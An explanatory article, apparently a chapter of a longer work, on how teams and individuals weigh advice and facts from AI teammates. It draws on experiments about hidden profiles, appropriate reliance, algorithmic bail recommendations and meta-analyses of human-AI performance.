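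A crowd can have more influence than one peer. In a 2020 experiment by Jinping Wang, Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar, described in Penn State's *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers*, 353 people looked at a screenshot of a website that gave feedback on photographs for business profiles. It showed an assessment by either a human or an AI expert, and other users' opinions. The AI expert influenced people's assessment of the photograph as much as the human expert did. But when other users liked the photograph and the expert did not, both kinds of expert lost influence.

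A negative assessment from a human expert had more influence when the expert was of similar national origin than when the expert's country was unknown. The AI's stated national origin made no such difference.

People may have had a good reason to side with the crowd in this case. A business photograph is meant to impress other people, so their liking it is direct evidence that it works, while an expert can only predict their reaction. Colleagues' enthusiasm for the larger city would give the marketing expert much weaker evidence of how many tickets would sell there.

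## How teams check what an AI teammate tells them

If the AI agent says the theatre in the smaller city sold out for a similar author in the spring, a colleague who remembers this from the accounts can confirm it. If nobody else has heard of it, the team may nod and go back to talking about the larger city.

Researchers who study group decisions call this kind of confirmation social validation. Groups treat a fact as more credible and more important when several members know it, and they tend to discount it when only one does. Some caution is sensible, since people misremember things and AIs make things up. But a group that ignores what only one member knows gains little from having members with different knowledge.

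### The information asymmetries model

*Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) includes social validation in a wider explanation of why groups make poor use of their members' knowledge. The paper's information asymmetries model describes a decision in three stages.

1. Before the discussion, each member knows some of the facts. If everyone's own facts favour the same option as all the facts together, a quick vote will find the best option. In a hidden profile, members' own facts favour a worse option.
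2. During the discussion, members may negotiate over which option to choose without going through the facts. When they do exchange facts, the ones that several people know come up more readily and get repeated more. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.
3. Each member then judges what they have heard. They give more weight to facts that others can confirm, to facts they already knew, and to facts that fit their preference.

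The model predicts that a group can outperform a vote or a single member only if its knowledge is unevenly spread and its members discuss and judge that knowledge evenly. Few groups manage this. In the experiments that Brodbeck and colleagues reviewed, groups without special help mostly solved 0 to 30 per cent of hidden profiles.

Listeners usually already know the facts that others can confirm, so it is hard to tell whether prior knowledge or confirmation makes those facts persuasive. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment that separated the two. Group members thought more highly of facts that others could corroborate, whether they already knew those facts or had just heard them from someone else.

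### A hidden profile with and without an AI

Suppose the editor, the marketing expert and the financial adviser are choosing between the smaller city (option A) and the larger one (option B). All three know the same three facts in favour of B. Each also knows two facts in favour of A that nobody else knows, and all the facts are equally important.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| What each member knows | 2 | 3 |
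| What the three know together | 6 | 3 |

Each member sees three facts for B and two for A and so prefers B, but the pooled facts favour A by six to three. Brodbeck and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about managers deciding which company to buy.

If each member has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has an 87.5 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.5³), while a fact that only one knows has a 50 per cent chance. On average, the team will hear 2.6 of the three facts for B and three of the six for A, so A's two-to-one lead almost disappears.

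The editor starts with two facts for A and three for B, and on average hears two more facts for A from the others. If the editor gives each of these less than half the weight of a familiar fact, B stays ahead. If the others had mentioned all four of their facts, the editor would have had to discount them by more than three quarters to prefer B. A team can therefore still choose A when members leave out some facts or partly discount what they hear, but it is more likely to choose B when they do both.

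Next, suppose the AI agent joins the team and it alone knows four of the six facts for A. The editor and the marketing expert each know one of the other two. The humans could now pool everything they know and still prefer B by three facts to two. The AI agent's four facts make A the better choice, but no human can confirm any of them, and they contradict what every human already thinks. If members give each one less than a quarter of the normal weight, the four together count for less than a single ordinary fact and B wins. The team could discuss all four at length and still not believe them enough to choose A.

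### Choosing a pilot with an AI on the team

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates to pilot long-distance flights. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. The students spent ten minutes memorising their facts about the candidates, then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Everyone in a team that chose Gamma earned an extra €3.

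The researchers used the 40 facts to make three profiles of 24 facts each. Sixteen facts appeared in all three profiles, and each profile had eight more that the others lacked. The table shows how the candidates looked to someone who knew one, two or all three of the profiles.

| Profiles known | Gamma's strengths and weaknesses | Each rival's strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
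| Two | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Three | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 |

The experiment compared three ways of distributing this knowledge:

- In 25 teams, three humans had one profile each and there was no AI.
- In 28 teams, three humans had one profile each and an AI teammate knew all 40 facts. It recommended Gamma. At least one human had seen every fact it knew.
- In the other 28 teams, two humans had one profile each and the AI had the third. Going by that profile alone, it recommended one of the rivals. Eight of its 24 facts were unknown to both humans.

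The AI was a chatbot called Alex, which used GPT-3.5 and ran on a laptop in the room. The researchers introduced it as part of the team but did not say how much information it had.

| | Humans only | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Facts in all profiles that the team mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Facts in only one profile that the team mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
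| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate. Teams with the partly informed AI exchanged more facts than human teams did but chose no better, and neither group did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Several findings suggest that members were wary of the partly informed AI. They trusted it less, questioned its answers more than twice as often, and made it repeat its information more. After adjusting for team size, they discussed its eight unique facts about three times as much as human teams did when a person held the same facts. In the videos, teams often seemed more surprised by a new fact from the AI than by one from a human.

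This discussion rarely changed anyone's mind. At least one member had preferred Gamma from the start in all eight successful teams with a partly informed AI and in six of the seven successful human teams. With the fully informed AI, success did not depend on having such a member. Zercher and colleagues conclude that people mistrusted the partly informed AI because they could not check its unique facts against their own knowledge, so they fell back on their first preferences.

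### Other explanations for the result

Zercher and colleagues call their study exploratory and offer this explanation for later experiments to test. They also turned some of their original research questions into hypotheses while revising the paper. *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a public summary of the study from the University of Mannheim, states more firmly that people trust information from an AI only if they can verify it against what they know.

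The experiment can't establish that, because the two AIs differed in more than how easily people could check their facts. The partly informed AI also knew less, recommended the wrong candidate, and worked with two humans instead of three. Members rated their trust after the discussion, so the lower score may partly reflect a fair judgement of bad advice.

The pairs also did not need the AI's unique facts. As the table of profiles shows, two profiles are enough to put Gamma ahead, so the two humans could have found the right answer by pooling what they had read. Disbelieving the AI therefore cannot by itself explain why most pairs failed, and they must also have made poor use of their own facts.

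Memory may have been a bigger problem than trust. On a test before the discussion, students remembered only two or three of the six facts they had read about each candidate. The fully informed AI could show them a complete list. Of the 22 teams that got this list, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that did not. Teams chose what to ask the AI, so more careful teams may have been more likely to ask for the list, but the gap is large.

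The partly informed AI could also show its full list, which made the rivals look better than Gamma. Five of the 22 teams that saw the list chose Gamma, compared with three of the six that did not, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Teams may have given the on-screen list more weight than what two people partly remembered. If so, some teams chose wrongly because they relied too much on the AI's facts.

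Team size also affects the comparison. Before the discussion, 21 per cent of the students in pairs with an AI preferred Gamma, compared with 19 per cent of those in human teams of three. If preferences were independent, about 38 per cent of the pairs and 46 per cent of the trios would have included a supporter of Gamma. The pairs therefore started with a slight disadvantage but did as well as the trios, so the AI may have helped a little.

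A better test would give every team the same AI, with the same facts and recommendation, and vary only whether a human also knew those facts. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this or directly replicated the pilot study.

### Attention without trust

An earlier section mentioned an experiment in which teams borrowed words from an AI they did not trust. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) describes it more fully. In the experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every few minutes, a recorded voice, called the AI "Puzzle Master", gave them a clue. Some teams heard helpful clues and others heard useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice.

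After each clue from the AI, teams talked more about whatever the clue had mentioned. They also used the AI's words for the puzzle's main elements about six percentage points more often. Teams with an unhelpful AI resisted its words for the main elements but picked up its words for minor ones. Yet 77 per cent of participants disagreed that the AI was part of their team, and those who had heard the unhelpful clues trusted it less.

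In the first 15 minutes, one team with an unhelpful AI mentioned the jewels on the chests seven times, always as "diamonds". Then a useless clue included the word "gems". The team called them "gems" the next eight times and started discussing the curse the clue was about. When a later clue contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see, one member suspected that the clues might be there to mislead them, but another answered, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master."

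In a second experiment, people kept using some of the AI's wording after they stopped working with it. Riedl and colleagues asked 97 people to answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, set to be either warm or formal. Each person then described the work to a human interviewer. They used an average of 3.00 words from their own chatbot's vocabulary and 2.79 from the vocabulary of chatbots in the other style. The effect is small, but the comparison is strict because both vocabularies came from the same complaints.

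These experiments do not show that an AI influences attention more than a person or a sheet of paper would. Riedl and colleagues think written instructions would probably have a similar effect. The title "Puzzle Master" may also have given the voice some authority, although few participants saw it as a leader.

The pilot experiment fits this pattern. Teams discussed the partly informed AI's unique facts more than either human's, although most teams rejected its candidate. If the AI agent at the publishing company keeps mentioning hotel costs, the team may spend the meeting on them, even if everyone doubts the figures and the choice of city depends on ticket sales.

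### Facts that only the AI knows

The main reason to want an AI on a team is to get facts that nobody else on the team knows, but these are also the hardest facts for the team to check. In the pilot experiment, the fully informed AI had only facts that at least one of the humans also knew. It collected them in one place, and people could confirm whatever they remembered. The partly informed AI provided eight new facts, which is closer to what the publisher would want from a data analyst, but teams gained little from them.

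If an AI contributes no facts, the team has none to check. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile about hiring a university lecturer or professor. In two thirds of the groups, an AI read the text chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. Its only information about the candidates came from what people wrote in the chat.

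All three members chose the best candidate in 33 per cent of groups without the AI and 57 per cent of groups with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. Members who received private messages did not share significantly more of these facts, but they repeated commonly known ones about half as often.

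This task was easier than a strict hidden profile because each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one of the three started out leaning towards the best one. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may come from greater agreement rather than better judgement.

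The experiment did not test the three kinds of message separately. Brodbeck and colleagues cite evidence that an appointed devil's advocate improves decisions less than real disagreement does, so the summaries and the encouragement may have produced most of the benefit.

In another hidden-profile experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions, according to Córdova and colleagues. They suggest their own AI did better because they designed it around known obstacles to pooling information.

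Córdova and colleagues also suggest that a facilitator might validate what members say by repeating it. This could help the team consider an unfamiliar fact fairly. But an AI that knows only what is in the chat adds no evidence when it repeats a member's claim, and the team might still count the claim twice, as in the correlation neglect described earlier.

When an AI has facts of its own, people need a way to check them without relying on a colleague's memory. Brodbeck and colleagues point out that some information comes with its own evidence, such as a chart in a boardroom. The AI agent could attach the theatre's box office report to its claim about the sold-out event. Zercher and colleagues advise managers to have teams check an AI's information against company data or original sources.

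A team can also accept a fact because it knows the person who supplied it is the expert on that subject. According to Brodbeck and colleagues, groups that know which member is expert in what discuss more of the facts that only one member holds and solve hidden profiles more often. The students in the pilot experiment could not reason this way about Alex because nobody had told them what it knew. The publisher's team could reason this way if it knew that the AI agent had complete sales records but no information about local bookshops.

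Even without outside evidence, people can check part of what an AI tells them and use the result to judge the rest. Both humans in each pair had read 16 of the partly informed AI's 24 facts. Suppose they remembered all 16 and found the AI right on every one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such estimates, gives a chance of (16 + 1) / (16 + 2), or about 94 per cent, that its next fact is also right. This assumes that the AI is as reliable on unfamiliar facts as on familiar ones. It may not be, because an AI is more likely to be wrong about an obscure provincial theatre than about something the whole team knows.

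Checking advice is harder when the evidence is vague. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, asked 256 people to work in pairs and choose the most efficient of ten travel routes, with advice from an imperfect AI. Some pairs had exact figures for factors such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities. Those without exact figures made worse choices, disagreed with the AI more and took longer to discuss its advice. They may have hesitated to accept advice they couldn't check, although vague figures would also make the choice harder without an AI.

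Pairs chose better routes after seeing the AI's advice than before. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute the improvement to people combining the advice with their own judgement, since they did not simply agree with the AI more. Teams in the pilot experiment needed to do something similar. The partly informed AI listed true facts but made a wrong recommendation because it had seen only part of the evidence. The best response was to believe the facts, ignore the recommendation and recount with everyone's facts.

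## When deference matches the AI's accuracy and what improves the match

A team that accepts an AI's facts but rejects its recommendation is relying on it selectively. Weight of advice and switching rate don't capture this, because they measure how far or how often people follow an AI, not whether they follow it in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The ability to tell them apart is called *discrimination*, and it is separate from how much people trust the AI overall.

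### One hundred decisions

Suppose the marketing expert has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions about the tour, such as whether an event needs a larger hall. The expert alone would get 70 right and the AI agent would get 80 right. If their errors are independent, the decisions divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 56 | 14 |
| Expert wrong | 24 | 6 |

When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so the advice can make a difference only in the 38 decisions where they disagree. The AI is right in 24 of those and the expert in 14. The number of correct final decisions is therefore:

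correct = 56 + 24 × (share of right advice followed) + 14 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| What the expert does in disagreements | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Times the expert follows the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 0% | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 38 | 80 |
| Follows it at random | 60% | 60% | about 23 | 76 |
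| Follows it selectively | 80% | 30% | about 23 | 85 |

The random follower and the selective follower switch to the AI's answer equally often, but the selective one gets nine more decisions right. More trust could raise the random follower's score from 76 to at most 80, so an expert can beat the AI only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Real people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but not well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AIs were right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 20 per cent of the cases where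 it was wrong. In the example, these rates would produce about 75 correct decisions, more than the expert would make alone but fewer than the expert would make by copying the AI.

Berger and colleagues separate discrimination from the general tendency to accept advice by using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception:

discrimination = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

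Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The random follower scores 0 and the selective one scores 1.37. The rates of 34 and 20 per cent give a score of 0.43.

### Why people find it hard to discriminate

One reason is that many people habitually average their own answer with the machine's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, showed 89 people a rectangle of blue and orange pixels and asked them to estimate the proportion of each colour. Participants then saw a machine's estimate, answered again and learned the true proportion. Each person did this many times, so the researchers could study individual habits. Some people gave less weight to advice far from their own answer, as if it made them doubt the machine, while others gave it more weight, as if it made them doubt themselves. But a simple average,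 which gives advice the same weight at any distance, best accounted for what people did.

Averaging works badly when one party sometimes knows something that the other does not. Suppose the AI agent forecasts sales of 140 tickets in each of two cities. In the first, the expert forecasts 200 because a school has reserved 60 seats, which the AI's data do not include. In the second, the expert forecasts 100 on a hunch. An expert who always averages the two forecasts ends up with 170 and 120. It would be better to use the expert's forecast in the first city and the AI's in the second, which gives 200 and 140.

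Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to give an algorithm's recommendations a fixed weight, regardless of how valuable their own information is. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

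In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they underestimated the AI. If that is generally true, praising the AI addresses only the smaller cause of underweighting.

People who trust an AI may be worse at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones, because they have less reason to check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and the two documents it had based the verdict on. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, then reported what had informed their decision. Those who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less (a correlation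 of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

The correlation is modest, and the researchers measured trust after the task, so it can't show which came first. People may have trusted the AI less because they had read the documents and found mistakes. Still, it suggests a campaign to increase trust could also reduce the checking people need to do to tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones.

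### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Professionals with real responsibilities have the same difficulty. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

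A judge who disagrees with the algorithm might simply prefer to release fewer people, so not every disagreement should count as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent it scored as safest.

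Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. But the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could measure how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and extend that trend to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given risk score were released.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The result was similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other aim.

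The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures the algorithm used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

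A rule against overrides would therefore help most of these judges and hurt a few. The court could not easily exempt those few, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them.

### Remedies that mainly change how often people follow an AI

Knowing an AI's overall accuracy helps people decide how often to follow it, but not in which cases. An expert who knew only the two accuracies in the 100-decision example could do no better than copy the AI every time. In Almog's picture-sorting experiment, participants knew how accurate the AI was, yet even those who did not expect a review of their choices would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Outcome feedback also doesn't help people decide when to follow an adviser if they learn only its overall accuracy.

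Other interventions directly target people's reluctance to use algorithms, known as algorithm aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on such interventions. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the context in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The paper lists telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms among the most promising approaches.

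In this meta-analysis, an intervention succeeds if it reduces aversion to AI, whether or not it improves decisions. Suppose an intervention made the expert in the example, who follows the AI at random, accept its answer in 80 per cent of disagreements instead of 60. The expert would get two more decisions right. If the expert were 80 per cent accurate and the AI 70 per cent, the same intervention would make the expert get two fewer right. Knowing that many others like the AI doesn't help the expert identify the decisions where it is wrong.

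More detailed advice can have the same effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several types of data and was right on 75 per cent of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each type of data, an explanation, or both.

| | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
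| Incorrect advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate responses overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall score rose because people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the score would have risen only from 55.8 to 56.4 per cent. Berger and colleagues also found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice across 16 conditions in which an AI explained its answers.

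Berger and colleagues propose a scheme in which people no longer decide whether to accept an AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this by combining judgements that people in the ten datasets had made without AI help. In every dataset, the simulated scheme was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and the overall gain was 4.45 percentage points.

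The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. These rates give a discrimination score of 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 for people who received advice, so most of the gain seems to come from using the AI's answer more often. In the 100-decision example, the scheme would produce about 80 correct decisions, the same as copying the AI.

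That may still be worthwhile where the law or the public requires a human decision, since a person would have approved every final answer. It takes more labour, because between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person. It also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones, showing them the AI's advice with some types of explanation worked better.

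### Remedies that help people choose when to follow it

To tell when to follow an AI's recommendation, people need information about the particular case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, argue that this includes both the AI's confidence in its answer and the person's own chance of being right. Somebody who would be right 80 per cent of the time on a case has reason to doubt an AI that is 65 per cent sure, but somebody who would be guessing does not.

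Ma and colleagues therefore estimated both the participant's and the AI's chances of being right. Participants first guessed whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year. A program inferred the rules that each participant seemed to use, and the participant could correct them. For each new case, the program applied those rules to similar cases with known answers to see how often the participant would have been right. The researchers then tested three ways of using the estimate in a study of 289 people, with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

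| What participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's advice and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice, with the AI's and the participant's chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Advice only after answering, if the participant was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| No specific advice, if the participant was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing only the AI's confidence made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing confidence alone, all three new designs reduced agreement with wrong advice, though the reduction for the display of both chances fell just short of significance. None significantly changed agreement with correct advice. This pattern is consistent with people better telling correct advice from wrong advice, but they were significantly more accurate overall only with the design that made them answer first.

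In the last design, the computer did much of the work of deciding when people should rely on it, by withholding advice. When people saw both estimates and had to judge for themselves, about a third followed whichever was higher and a quarter ignored them. Almost as many doubted that a program could estimate their ability. The method also needs similar cases with known answers, which the publisher would not have for a new kind of event.

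A simpler approach is to tell people what information the AI uses. This reduced prediction error by 25 per cent in Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment, even though the algorithm's workings remained hidden. If the marketing expert knows that the AI agent's data exclude school bookings, the expert can tell when to depart from its forecast. A third experiment reduced error by 34 per cent by encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information.

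This remedy fits the bail court evidence, where the successful judges seem to have added relevant facts the algorithm did not have. But it requires people to know which of their additional facts matter, and the weaker judges also used information the algorithm lacked.

Giving people the evidence behind an AI's answer may help them detect mistakes even when they have no information that the AI lacks. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was correct and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Some also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but neither type of explanation significantly changed either rate.

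Fewer participants opened all the documents when they had an explanation (55 to 57 per cent) than when they had none (83 per cent). The documents were beside the verdict and took one click to open. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources, so convenience may matter a great deal.

The gap between 73 and 36 per cent is promising, but every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap was due to the evidence. The AI was also less certain about some verdicts, and participants took that into account. A fair test would give everyone the same verdicts with the same levels of certainty, and randomly assign who could see the documents.

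### Humans and AI compared with either alone

People who often follow a more accurate AI, but don't distinguish well between its right and wrong recommendations, should do better than they would alone but worse than the AI. The random follower, for example, makes 76 correct decisions, compared with 70 alone and 80 for the AI. Experiments on human-AI combinations show the same pattern on average.

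A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older types of AI. Humans working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss came from decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. The meta-analysis found no clear loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

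*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations beat the better party by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. People's habit of keeping their own answer could explain part of this difference. At the rates Berger and colleagues found, the expert in the 100-decision example gets five fewer decisions right than the AI. If the expert were 80 per cent accurate and the AI 70 per cent, the same rates would give about 80 correct decisions, so the habit would do no harm.

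*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 cases where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. Newer AI has therefore not removed the problem, although the studies vary widely and, because of peer review, lag behind the latest models.

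In these experiments, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over humans alone. People can beat their solo performance just by following a better AI more often, so this result is compatible with the finding that explanations do little to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Having the human and the AI handle different parts of the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign these features at random, and they treat the patterns as ideas for further experiments.

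Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly on their own and GPT-4o answered 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. A conversation with an AI may give people useful reasoning even when its final answer is wrong.

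Beating an AI becomes harder as it improves. If the AI in the example were right in 95 of the 100 decisions, the selective expert would get only about 92 right and would do better to copy it. An expert who caught half of the AI's mistakes would have to accept 94 per cent of its correct advice when they disagreed to match its accuracy, compared with 71 per cent when the AI was right in 80.

Dividing the decisions between people and the AI avoids some of this difficulty. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Once the cases were divided this way, also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no benefit. The publisher could do the same with the AI agent's forecasts if the agent is usually right when it is confident.
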